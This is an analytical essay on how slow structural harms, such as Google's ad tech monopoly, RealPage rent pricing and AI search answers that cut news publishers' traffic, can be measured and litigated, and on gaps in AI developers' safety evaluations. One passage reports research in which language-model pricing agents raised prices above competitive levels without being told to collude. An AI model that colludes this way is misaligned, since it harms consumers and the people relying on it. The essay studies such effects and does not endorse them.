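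Google's auction rules gave AdX further advantages. From 2010, "first look" let AdX buy an ad space before other exchanges could bid. "Last look" let it see the best rival bid and then decide whether to beat it. Suppose the best rival bid is $5 and an advertiser on AdX would have bid $7 without seeing it. With last look, AdX can win at $5.01, so the publisher gets almost $2 less, ignoring fees. In 2019 Google also stopped publishers from setting different minimum prices for different buyers, so a publisher could no longer require a higher price from AdX alone.

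### What the court found in 2025

On April 17, 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal court in eastern Virginia ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two markets, one for publisher ad servers and one for ad exchanges. She also found that Google had unlawfully tied its ad exchange, AdX, to its publisher ad server, DFP, by making publishers take one product to get the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals*, her opinion cited an estimate that Google handled 91 percent of the world's ad server impressions (individual showings of an ad) in 2022. AdX had kept its 20 percent fee for more than a decade, which is a sign of monopoly power because rivals normally undercut a high fee.

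Brinkema rejected the government's third claim, which concerned advertiser ad networks. These bundle ad space from many publishers and match it with advertisers. The claim failed because the government defined the market poorly, according to *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), a summary of the ruling by the law firm Jenner & Block. Brinkema also declined to find that Google's purchases of the ad technology companies DoubleClick and Admeld were anticompetitive.

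The ruling therefore covers less than the government alleged. The Department of Justice (2025) accused Google of subverting competition for over 15 years, through acquisitions as well as auction manipulation. The government sued in January 2023, so the alleged conduct goes back to about 2008, the year Google completed its purchase of DoubleClick.

The legal reasoning is also disputed. ITIF's *Ad Tech Decision Against Google Rests on Shaky Legal Reasoning* (2025), from a technology policy think tank, argues that real-time access to AdX is a design choice about how Google works with competitors rather than a separate product. On that view, Brinkema should have used the standards for companies that favour their own products or refuse to deal with rivals, which are generally harder to meet. Jenner & Block explain that she had considered the refusal-to-deal defence but rejected it because Google's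 policy coerced its own customers, the publishers.

That disagreement is about legal categories. Publishers would have lost the same amount under either reading, but Google might owe them nothing if ITIF is right. Brinkema did not need to know the amount to decide whether Google held monopoly power and had used unlawful means to get or keep it. A steady 20 percent fee could help to answer that question without anyone calculating what a competitive fee would have been.

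### Sixteen years from first look to a remedy

| Date | Event | Years since 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | AdX gets first look | 0 |
| January 2023 | The government sues | 13 |
| September 2024 | Trial on whether Google broke the law | 14 |
| April 2025 | Brinkema rules that it did | 15 |
| September–October 2025 | Trial on remedies | 15 |
| September 2, 2026 | Brinkema refuses to break up the business | 16 |
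| October 2, 2026 | The two sides file a draft final judgment | 16 |

The government wanted Google to sell AdX, publish the code that picks the winning ad in DFP, and sell the rest of DFP if competition had not returned after three years. Brinkema refused all of this but accepted most of the proposed rules on Google's conduct. According to the Department of Justice (2026), AdX will have to submit real-time bids to rival ad servers, and both AdX and DFP will have to work with Prebid, an open-source system that collects bids from several exchanges. The order also prohibits first look and last look.

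In the opinion, unsealed on September 16, the judge called a sale "neither realistic nor needed," as quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. PPC Land lists several practical reasons reported when she ruled: there was no obvious buyer, appeals could delay a sale for years, and small publishers who use DFP for free might suffer.

Brinkema also thought that "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" could arrive before a long breakup was finished, although she accepted that AI had changed ad technology less than search. This argument is discouraging for anyone who hopes courts will repair slow harms. The longer a case takes, the more likely it is that a new technology is about to change the market, which makes it easier to argue for a milder remedy. The argument may still have been correct here, because a new owner of AdX would have fewer ads to sell if AI answers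 greatly reduce visits to websites.

The draft judgment includes both sides' wording where the DOJ and Google disagree. Rijo (2026), in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*, reported on October 6 that Judge Brinkema had not yet signed it. Publishers outside the United States might wait up to 24 months under Google's wording. The rules would last six years. Brinkema expects Google to implement them within 15 months, so publishers may not feel their full effect until about 2028.

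Appeals could change the outcome. Google has said since April 2025 that it intends to appeal the finding that it broke the law. The Department of Justice is still reviewing its options. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the department has left open the possibility of challenging the refusal to order a breakup. Either side would normally wait for the final judgment before appealing.

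None of this compensates publishers for past losses. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, writes that the opinion suggests publishers were harmed most, but that the government did not seek restitution for them. The government did propose a fund equal to half of Google's revenue from AdX and DFP, partly to help publishers switch to other ad servers and partly to pay an open-source body to run DFP. The fund would have been based on Google's revenue, which may be very different from publishers' losses.

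### How much of the news industry's decline this explains

The published accounts of the ruling don't estimate news publishers' losses, but we can work out a rough limit for the part that comes from AdX's fee. US newspapers' advertising income was $49 billion in 2000. The Pew Research Center puts it at $9.8 billion in 2022, of which 48 percent, or $4.7 billion, was digital. Annual income therefore fell by about $39 billion, before adjusting for inflation.

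If all of newspapers' digital advertising income had come through AdX after a 20 percent fee, advertisers would have paid $5.9 billion, of which Google would have kept $1.2 billion. Newspapers would have recovered about 3 percent of the fall in their advertising income if AdX had charged no fee, and 1.5 percent if it had charged half as much. The real figures are probably lower, because newspapers sell many ads directly or through other exchanges.

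The fee is only part of the harm. Rules like last look could also reduce what advertisers bid, which the calculation omits. Google's conduct would account for a tenth of the $39 billion only if it cost newspapers $3.9 billion in 2022. Their digital ad income would then have been 83 percent higher without it, a very large effect for a set of auction rules. Smaller losses could still have grown over time if newspapers that earned less cut reporters and then lost readers.

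The dates also limit how much of the loss Google's conduct can explain. By 2008, two years before first look began, newspapers' annual income from classified ads was already $9.6 billion below its 2000 level. The effect of changed reading habits is harder to separate from that of Google's conduct, since a newspaper with fewer visitors has less ad space to sell, whatever fee the exchange charges. Google's conduct probably made online advertising a worse replacement for lost print income, but it probably wasn't the main reason newspapers lost that income.

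Tech Policy Press' *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You Too* suggests that publishers also put up paywalls to compensate for the monopoly's effects. That fits Seamans and Zhu's model, in which lost advertising leads to higher subscription prices. But publishers had many other reasons to put up paywalls, and nobody seems to have measured how much the monopoly contributed.

### Damages suits need a number

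Private lawsuits may eventually produce better estimates. In October 2025 a federal court in New York ruled that plaintiffs there could rely on the Virginia findings instead of proving Google's conduct again. They must still prove that the conduct injured them, and by how much. Vox Media and The Atlantic sued in January 2026, and PPC Land (2026) also lists a suit by Raptive, which represents more than 6,000 websites.

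Teads claims that rival exchanges would have won 6.88 trillion more impressions between 2017 and 2023 if Google Ads had bid through them as other buying tools do. That is an estimate of the exchanges' lost business. Publishers still got paid when their ad space sold through AdX instead of a rival, so they lost only the difference in price. If that difference were 10 cents per thousand impressions (an invented figure), publishers would have lost $688 million over the seven years. At a dollar per thousand, they would have lost $6.9 billion.

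In Britain, a group acting for publishers has claimed up to £13.6 billion. This is the group's own figure and covers all kinds of websites and apps, so newspapers' share would be much smaller.

An expert witness could estimate the price difference by rerunning old auctions from their records under lawful rules. In the last-look example above, the expert would replace the $5.01 sale with a $7 one. The expert would need the losing bids as well as the winning ones. Because advertisers choose their bids with the rules in mind, the expert would also have to make assumptions about how they would have bid under the lawful rules, and about whether new exchanges would have entered the market and cut fees.

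The remedy could provide better evidence. If Google succeeds in making publishers outside the United States wait longer for it, economists could compare their ad income with that of American publishers, as in a staggered launch. The delay would be bad for the publishers who wait, but it would let economists estimate what publishers gain when the conduct stops. That gain may differ from what publishers lost during the conduct, because exchanges that shut down years ago won't reappear.

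### RealPage and the price of an apartment

The harm from RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, is easier to quantify. Its recommendations drew on private data from competing landlords who also used the software. The software was working as intended, so if it raised rents across a city, that would be a structural harm.

Landlords adopted such software at different times, which gave economists a comparison group that the ad server market lacks. Calder-Wang and Kim, in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, compared buildings that used pricing software with others in the same market. Rents in the buildings with the software rose more in good times and fell more in bad times. That pattern doesn't prove coordination, because a landlord acting alone would also want to respond quickly to demand.

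To separate the two explanations, they modelled how renters choose between apartments. They then calculated what landlords would charge if each maximised its own profit, and if those using the same software maximised their combined profit. The second model fitted the actual rents better, and its rents were about $25 a month higher per apartment. In December 2024 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers published a higher estimate, an average of $70 a month for apartments whose landlords used the software, or $3.8 billion in total for 2023.

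These estimates depend heavily on the models of demand and cost. Simply comparing buildings with and without the software would depend less on those models, but it would miss some of the market-wide effect, because landlords without the software can also charge more when their competitors do.

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024. The department and the company agreed to settle in November 2025. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing or pay a penalty, but it accepted a monitor and limits on its use of competitors' private data, which would have to be at least 12 months old. In a separate case brought by renters, a group of landlords agreed to pay more than $141 million.

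Economists estimated the harm from RealPage in dollars per month, but the federal case against the company ended without a trial to test those estimates. In Google's case, a judge ruled that the company had broken the law, but nobody has a good estimate of what that cost newspapers. One reason is that almost every large publisher used Google's ad server, DFP. It handled 91 percent of impressions, so the few publishers that used something else are probably too unusual to make a good comparison.

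### Publishers' suits over AI search

Publishers who sue over AI answers have a harder legal problem than those who sue over ad technology, because they cannot rely on the Virginia ruling, which concerned ad servers and exchanges.

Helena World Chronicle, a newspaper publisher in Arkansas, sued Google in December 2023 on behalf of publishers generally. It argued that Google had used its power in search to take their content, readers and advertising income. The suit covered Google's early AI products as well as older features that display publishers' material. A federal court dismissed the suit in March 2026. The court's objections included problems with the publishers' market data.

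A plaintiff in a monopoly case needs market data to identify a market in which the defendant has power and to connect the harm to the use of that power. Google's large share of searches, for example, doesn't by itself give it a monopoly in online news. The US government investigated Google for years and had access to its internal documents, but it still lost its claim over advertiser networks because it had not defined the market well enough.

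Private plaintiffs usually have to get past this stage before they can demand the defendant's records. A local newspaper therefore needs reasonably good public data before it has a chance to see the private data that would prove its case. Website traffic estimates may not be enough if they disagree with one another or cover mostly national publishers.

Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google over AI Overviews in September 2025. It alleges that Google makes publishers supply material for AI answers as a condition of appearing in ordinary search results. The alleged condition resembles the tie between AdX and DFP, since in both cases publishers accept something they don't want in order to keep something they can't do without. Google has called the claims meritless.

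Penske also says that by the end of 2024, its income from affiliate links, which pay a commission when a reader buys a product, had fallen by more than a third from its peak. AI Overviews became widely available in the United States only in May 2024, so any earlier fall must have had another cause. Without monthly data, the figure is weak evidence that AI Overviews caused the loss.

The experiment that hid AI Overviews from some users gives publishers much better evidence of causation. But it compares Google with Overviews to Google without them. If the unlawful act is forcing publishers to take part, the right comparison is to a Google that still shows Overviews but lets publishers opt out.

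The difference could be large. Suppose a publisher would get 100 search visits without Overviews and gets 84 with them. If the publisher could refuse to take part, Google would still place Overviews written from other sites above many of the publisher's links, and the publisher might get 88 visits (an invented figure). It then loses 16 visits because of Overviews, but only four because of the unlawful part of Google's conduct. If most publishers refused, Google might have too little material to write useful answers about news, and the number of visits under lawful conduct could be much closer to 100. A court would have to decide which situation is more realistic, and it can't learn that from experiments on individual users.

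### Evidence to keep for a later court

Someone who monitors a new AI product can't know which lawsuits will follow, but some records are likely to matter in any of them.

| What a court may ask | Records to keep | Who has them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the market change? | Each publisher's monthly visits, subscriptions and ad income, starting before the launch | Publishers |
| Did the product cause it? | Dates and places of each launch and rule change, and results of the company's own tests | The AI or search company |
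| What would have happened if the company had acted lawfully? | All bids and fees in ad auctions; for AI answers, the sources used and the clicks each received | Ad exchanges and search companies |
| Did publishers have a real choice? | Old contracts, opt-out settings and notices of changed terms | Both sides |
| What did the public lose? | Staff lists by beat, and records of which meetings reporters attended | Newspapers and town clerks |

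Publishers can save their own records without anyone's permission, including those from before a launch. When they cut a job, they should also write down why. A note made that week is more believable than an explanation written for a lawsuit five years later, though it doesn't prove the cause.

The company's own records are harder to secure. In the ad technology case, internal documents showed that Google had studied shutting down AdX and publishing DFP's auction code, two ideas close to what the government later requested. But in the Department of Justice's 2025 announcement, Assistant Attorney General Abigail Slater accused Google of having "destroyed and hid information" about its illegal conduct. An outside monitor with no legal powers can't stop a company from deleting messages, but it can save public terms, help pages and product announcements as they appear. Regulators can require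 companies to keep the rest. Even a court-appointed monitor may have limited access. Rijo notes that Google and the government still disagree about the monitor's authority in this case.

Changes in how companies count things also need recording. From February 17, 2027, two of Google's ad products for publishers, AdSense and Ad Manager, will count a display impression when the ad starts to appear on the screen instead of when it begins to download. The number of impressions will fall even if readership stays the same. According to PPC Land, data for estimating the difference go back to August 12, 2026, so publishers using Ad Manager have about six months to compare the two methods. If they don't save those figures, an expert in a future trial could mistake the drop caused by the new definition for a loss of readers.

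Plaintiffs generally have four years to sue for damages under federal antitrust law, though a government case can pause that period. A publisher that waits as long as economists took to measure Craigslist's effects may be unable to recover its earliest losses, so it needs to start keeping records well before anyone can tell whether it has a case.

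## What safety evaluations can and cannot capture

Economists and courts usually study a harm after the product that caused it has spread. AI developers test their models before release, when they can still change or withhold them. Detecting a slow structural harm at that stage could save years of waiting, but developers design their safety evaluations to find other kinds of harm.

Benchmarks give a model a fixed set of tasks and score its answers. Other evaluations test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Red teams try to provoke harmful output, and uplift studies measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than without it. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reviews these methods (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). It notes that the worst behaviour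 testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model can do.

Much safety evaluation looks for rare, bad outputs, but a newspaper loses visits when a model answers ordinary questions well. Suppose a model gives a million correct answers about town councils and one answer that helps a criminal. A safety team would look for the harmful answer, even though the correct ones are what reduce the newspaper's visits. A model that scores higher on an accuracy benchmark could even reduce visits further, since readers have less reason to check an answer they can trust.

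Measures of AI ethics also mostly assess the system itself. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 such measures from 257 papers, mostly published before late 2023. Of these measures, 57 percent assessed the model, 43 percent its output, and 25 percent how users interact with the output; some measures fit more than one category. Rismani and colleagues argue that safety depends on how technology, people and organisations interact, so harm can occur even when every component works as intended.

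### What the developers' frameworks cover

The leading developers publish frameworks that set out which risks they test for and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is limited to "severe risks stemming from high-impact capabilities". It covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and misaligned models. It mentions "structural risks" only as one of the ways in which AI that speeds up AI research could lead to severe harm. Google leaves other risks to its wider responsibility practices, so the framework doesn't cover the effect of its AI Overviews on publishers.

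Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It leaves other concerns to the company's usage policy and "societal impacts research". Anthropic publishes research on jobs, including one of the exposure measures that economists use, but the scaling policy's thresholds concern weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research.

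OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage" in its definition of severe harm. American newspapers' annual advertising income was about $39 billion lower in 2022 than in 2000, and a shortfall of that size adds up to more than $200 billion in six years. That total doesn't measure the damage, because much of the money was a gain to advertisers or other companies. OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if it meets five criteria, and a decline like the newspapers' would probably fail at least three of them.

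| OpenAI's criterion | Would the newspaper path meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| Plausible: someone can identify a causal path to severe harm | Partly. Craigslist provides evidence for the path, but not for harm on this scale |
| Measurable: tests of the model's capabilities closely track the potential harm | No. The harm depends heavily on how a company uses the model |
| Severe: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Unknown. Nobody has put a value on the lost reporting |
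| Net new: impossible with the tools available in 2021 | Probably not. Craigslist did similar damage with a simple website |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it | Probably not. The harm takes years, and governments can pay for reporting |

The last criterion excludes most slow harms almost by definition. It is reasonable because a slow harm leaves time to respond and a biological attack may not. But the extra time only helps if someone is watching for the harm, and economists took about 21 years to trace Craigslist's effects from advertising to elections.

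OpenAI may change these criteria. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI was still using the framework's thresholds on September 1, when it published *Path to Astra*. The policy agenda it published in June (OpenAI, 2026) does address economic effects, but under the heading "Workforce and economic transition", which is separate from the one for safety.

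The EU's rules leave more room for slow structural harms. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the code asks developers to look for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and "societal well-being". Its examples include harm to democratic processes. A developer could reasonably include the loss of local reporting among these risks.

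It would not have to, however. The code names only four risks that every signatory must assess: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with the code covers those four. The Act also defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. A company could argue that lost visits come from where it puts the answer on the page, and that a much weaker model would have the same effect.

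A pre-release study of AI answers and news would fit better into a search company's duties under the EU's Digital Services Act than into a model developer's safety framework, because the Act regulates products. It requires the largest search engines to assess risks to media pluralism every year and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

### Whether the harm belongs to the model

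There is a serious argument that no evaluation of a model could capture these harms. Suppose a newspaper and a search engine license the same model. A reporter uses it to search ten years of council minutes and finds a good story. The search engine uses it to answer residents' questions about that story, so that few of them visit the newspaper's site. The model is identical in both cases, so a test of the model alone cannot distinguish the helpful product from the harmful one.

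The harm depends partly on decisions made after training, such as where a product appears and what it costs. In the experiment that hid AI Overviews, nearly all the lost clicks came from Overviews at the very top of the page. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of AI layoffs, when there are many firms, they automate half as much work if AI costs 65 percent of a wage instead of 30 percent, even though the AI's abilities are the same. The harm also depends on how many people adopt the product, what rival companies offer, and how publishers and employers adapt.

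This argument is correct, but it would also rule out some evaluations that developers already run. A model's knowledge of virology harms nobody until someone misuses it, so testers assume that such a person exists and estimate how much the model would help them. Testers could make similar assumptions about a market. In some ways this is easier, because the company chooses the price and placement itself and usually knows both before launch.

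The company doesn't control how rivals, publishers and employers will respond, and this part of the argument is much harder to answer. The company can still learn something about the product and how people use it from a pre-release test, if it tests the whole product and not only the model.

Testing the whole product would be consistent with ordinary risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the first step of that process as setting the scope, including downstream uses and "broader socio-economic or political factors", and notes that this step determines which impacts people consider later. If a company leaves publishers out of the scope, better testing afterwards won't cover harms to them.

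### Testing how well an answer replaces its source

The simplest approach is to test the AI's answers themselves. Testers could write ten questions that a resident might have about a newspaper's report of a council meeting, show people only the AI answer, and count how many of the questions those people can answer. A product that lets people answer nine of the questions is a closer substitute for the article than one that lets them answer three.

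Researchers have done more work on source credit, meaning whether an answer correctly names and links to where its facts came from. In early 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from ten articles from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Today's tools are probably much better, but the test costs little to run, and a company could repeat it before every release.

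But crediting sources well may do little for a newspaper's income. The Pew study found that people hardly ever click on the sources cited in an AI Overview, so a product could get a perfect score for crediting sources and still take nearly all of a newspaper's visits. The ten-question test is more relevant to the harm, but it too doesn't measure how many people will see the answer or whether they would otherwise have visited the newspaper.

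### Testing tasks

The equivalent test for entry-level jobs is whether AI can do the work. Exposure scores estimate this by rating descriptions of tasks. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, uses real work products. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks from their jobs, and other experts compared the AI's work with a human's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. By December, OpenAI reported about 71 percent for its own GPT-5.2.

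A leading developer already runs an economically relevant test on its models, though the test doesn't measure any of the risks tracked in its safety framework. Results on the test also improved so quickly that a company using the September result to predict effects on hiring would have needed a new prediction within three months.

We can't tell from a high score whether employers will hire fewer people. The testers gave the models well-defined tasks, while part of a junior employee's job is to find out what the task is. Employers may also use the time they save to take on more work.

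Task tests also miss the newspaper path almost completely. Sitting through a council meeting and talking to people afterwards is hard for a language model, so a task test would probably rate that part of a reporter's job as fairly safe. But the reporter in the newspaper example loses the job because the paper loses its readers to AI. Task tests only identify workers whom AI might replace, so they miss those whose employers lose income to it.

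### Trials with a group that doesn't get the feature

User trials, such as Agarwal and Sen's experiment on AI Overviews, measure what people do with a product, which the previous two tests cannot do. Google could have run a trial with far more people before it launched Overviews in May 2024. Safety teams know the method well because uplift studies use the same design.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, describes field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company that randomly gave some software developers access to GitHub Copilot. Across 4,867 developers, access raised the number of completed tasks by about 26 percent, with a wide margin of error. Less experienced developers adopted the tool more readily and gained more from it.

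The trial cannot show whether this is good for beginners. If 100 developers become 26 percent more productive and their employer has a fixed amount of work, it needs only about 79. If cheaper software leads customers to order 40 percent more of it, the employer needs about 111. (The fixed workload and the 40 percent are invented.) The trial would give the same result in both cases because it measures work per person, not demand for it.

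A trial on readers also doesn't measure how publishers respond. Still, a rough estimate before May 2024 of how many clicks an AI Overview removes would have been useful, because publishers could have planned for the loss and Google would have found it harder to dispute.

### Simulated markets

A simulation can include the reactions that a user trial leaves out. Researchers create buyers and sellers, let language models make their decisions, and track prices and sales. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, released in November 2025, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. The customer agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so a business gained 10 to 30 times as much advantage from responding quickly as from having a better product. If people shopped through such agents, businesses with better products but slower responses could lose customers even though no agent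 had broken a rule.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* comes closer to a familiar structural harm. In their experiments, language models set prices for competing sellers, and prices rose above the competitive level although nobody had told the models to collude. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went. RealPage's rent software raised the same concern in a real market, but only after landlords had been using it for years.

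Both simulations model markets in which AI agents would themselves do the buying or selling, so the simulated agents may be fairly realistic. A simulation of local news would be much less realistic because it would have to simulate human readers, advertisers, and an editor who decides whether to cut the council reporter or the restaurant column. The editor's decision matters most, and a language model playing an editor might just repeat what people have written about newspapers.

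Researchers could test such a simulation on a past case. They could start with newspapers as they were in 2000, introduce a free classified ads site like Craigslist, and see whether the papers cut politics editors more than sports editors, as real ones did. A language model's training data may include accounts of what happened, so the researchers would have to disguise the case. A simulation that failed this check wouldn't deserve much trust about AI answers. If the simulation passed, it could help show which assumptions matter most, and it could include several companies' products at once, which is difficult in a real trial.

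### Launching in some regions later

A company can learn more if it releases a product in randomly chosen regions first and in the others a year later. Everyone in a region then gets the product at about the same time, so local publishers and employers have a reason to respond. Choosing the regions at random also removes a weakness of the Craigslist studies, which relied on the argument that the site hadn't gone first to places where newspapers were already failing.

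Technology companies know how to run experiments on whole regions. In 2011 Jon Vaver and Jim Koehler of Google published a guide to geo experiments, which randomly assign regions to see different advertising and then compare the results. The same method could measure a product's effect on local news sites.

Statisticians can work out in advance what such a launch would detect. The United States has 210 television markets. Suppose a company delays its product in 105 of them, and that search visits to local news sites normally change by different amounts in different markets, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is

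10 × √(1/105 + 1/105) ≈ 1.4 points

A trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error, which is roughly 4 percentage points here, so it would easily detect a 16 percent fall in search visits. A fall in newsroom staff would be harder to detect. If staff numbers vary twice as much between markets as visits do, the trial can reliably detect only a fall of about 8 percent or more, and one year is probably too short for the product to have cut staff by that much. Both standard deviations are invented. A delay of a year would therefore give good evidence about visits, some evidence about income, and little about council coverage.

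A regional comparison also doesn't work for national newspapers, because a single newsroom serves readers in both groups. If a national paper makes cuts, readers in every region lose the same coverage, and the comparison shows no difference.

The larger problem is that a company can delay only its own product. Suppose three companies each provide AI answers to a third of a newspaper's potential readers, and together they reduce its visits from 100 to 84. One company then tests its effect by withholding its product from some regions. If four in five of its users there switch to a rival's answers, the newspaper regains only about one of the 16 lost visits. If each company runs this test separately, the three results add up to only about three lost visits.

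Each company would have correctly measured the effect of holding back alone, and that effect would be small because the harm is structural. Anthropic describes a similar problem with catastrophic risks. It previously committed to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, because the total risk depends on many developers.

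To measure the combined effect, all the companies would have to delay their products in the same regions. They are unlikely to arrange this themselves, and competition authorities might object if they did, so a government would probably have to organise it. Even then, anyone in those regions could run an open-weight model.

### Proposals to widen evaluation

Several research groups want evaluations to cover more than a model's output. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish three orders of effects. First-order effects concern the immediate outputs, such as whether an answer is accurate. Second-order effects are the longer-term results of using the system, and third-order effects are broader changes from AI's role in society. Benchmarks measure only first-order effects. The lost reporter is somewhere between a second-order and a third-order effect.

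They mainly propose field testing, in which hundreds or thousands of people use an AI system over days or weeks while researchers record what they do. They recommend assigning participants at random and consulting outsiders who might be affected before deciding what to measure. For AI answers, those outsiders could include local publishers, who would presumably ask the researchers to count visits to their sites. Repeated sessions would also help, because people's habits may change as they get used to AI answers.

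But field testers observe people who use the product, not the newspaper or the town it covers. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that even results from thousands of people "do not automatically ladder up to societal insights" about democracy, the workforce or the economy. They also note that there is no infrastructure yet for evaluating second-order effects, and suggest testing hubs that bring together universities, companies and civil society.

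In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues likewise call the downstream consequences of AI "diffuse and systemic" and their study "greatly under-emphasized". They list labour, inequality and market concentration among the subjects for field tests, and suggest starting with small, controlled tests and gradually expanding them, as in drug trials. If companies also chose at random where to expand first, they would have a comparison group at little extra cost.

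The Consensus cites one encouraging example of early detection. Researchers who analysed posts on a ChatGPT discussion forum found that talk of emotional dependence had risen sharply almost six months before the mainstream press reported on it. That worked because the people affected were users and wrote about it. Residents of a town without a council reporter may not know what they are missing, so forum posts would be a poor way to find that harm. The Consensus also excludes policy research, so it doesn't discuss who should pay for such studies or what should follow from them.

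Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, propose three layers of external evaluation. Simulated users would constantly probe AI systems, human experts would investigate what the simulations turn up, and monitors would follow real use over time, as drug regulators do. The proposal focuses on how AI affects people at different ages, not on how it affects markets. Williams and Scurrell worry that people aged 18 to 25 may rely on AI before they have learned to do the work themselves, though they acknowledge that nobody has documented this systematically.

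Some young people may learn less because they use AI at work, and others because AI leaves them with no job to learn in. Monitoring users could reveal the first problem but not the second, since people who weren't hired don't appear in any product's logs. A newspaper that loses its readers doesn't appear there either. All three proposals would improve what we know about users, but covering everyone else would require other sources, such as payroll records and publishers' accounts.

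### Who should run the tests

Williams and Scurrell also argue that developers can't be trusted to evaluate themselves. A company that wants to release a product has a reason to design tests that the product will pass. They think this problem is worst for slow harms, which "surface slowly and attribute poorly". A missed security flaw may embarrass a company within weeks, but the company may never find out that it underestimated its effect on newspapers.

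The conflict of interest is especially direct for economic effects. When a publisher loses visits, users may be spending that time with the AI company's own product, and a published estimate of the loss could become evidence in a lawsuit. The company's lawyers might well advise it not to test for the loss.

Outsiders can't easily do this work without the company. Agarwal and Sen could study only about a thousand people on desktop computers, whereas Google could randomise millions of users, including those on phones. The company should probably run the trial, while outside researchers design it, register the plan in advance, and have the right to publish the result.

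Outside assessment already exists for other risks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. It doesn't cover economic effects, but the same rules could apply to economists who study a new search feature.

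Even if a company is perfectly honest, it is not obvious that its safety team should decide for a whole country whether the time a product saves users outweighs the loss of council reporting. If companies had to withhold any product that threatened an existing business, Craigslist might never have opened, and people who placed classified ads would have missed out on billions of dollars in savings. Established firms would also have a strong incentive to exaggerate their losses. These are good reasons not to let a developer's economic test decide a release by itself, but they are weak reasons not to run the test and publish the result, which would leave the decision to others and give them better evidence.

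The table shows the earliest stage at which someone could get useful evidence on each link, assuming that the company cooperates.

| Link | Earliest useful evidence | Local news | Entry-level work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product | Testable before release | How many of a reader's questions the AI answer settles | Which of a beginner's tasks the tool can do, and at what price |
| Changed behaviour | Testable before release, but only over weeks | Clicks by users with and without the feature | How managers with and without the tool assign tasks |
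| Lost revenue or work | Measurable after release | Publishers' income in early and delayed regions | Hiring by employers that got the tool early or late |
| Lost institutional capacity | Measurable after release, over several years | Number of reporters covering local government | Number of experienced engineers at public agencies |
| Weaker public function | Measurable after release, if someone starts counting early | Share of council meetings with a reporter present | How long agencies take to repair their systems |
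| Public outcome | Neither, for any single product | Officials' pay and taxes have too many other causes | Late payments have too many other causes |

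## Deciding when to act on incomplete evidence

The later links in the newspaper path take years to measure, and a newspaper may close in that time. Someone therefore has to decide whether to act on evidence about the earlier links alone.

In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) called this problem the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't yet know its social effects. By the time they know the effects, the technology is so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that the groups that grow up around a technology have an interest in keeping it and obstruct control.

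With slow structural harms, the damaged institution may be harder to restore than the technology is to change. Only two years after their US launch, Google's AI Overviews have more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to company figures in InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026). Because Overviews are software, Google could presumably remove them from one country's results fairly quickly. It would be much harder to restore a newspaper that has dismissed its editors and lost its readers.

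Collingridge recommended decisions that people can easily reverse or correct when they turn out to be wrong, because he didn't think better prediction would solve the dilemma. His advice seems right for AI and news, given how long economists took to trace Craigslist's effects.

### Comparing the two mistakes

A government can fail to act on a real harm, or it can act on a harm that doesn't exist. Let *p* be the probability that the harm is real, *L* the loss that acting would avoid if it is real (after subtracting what the measure costs), and *C* the cost of acting if it is not. Acting is worthwhile when

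*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

or, equivalently, when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*).

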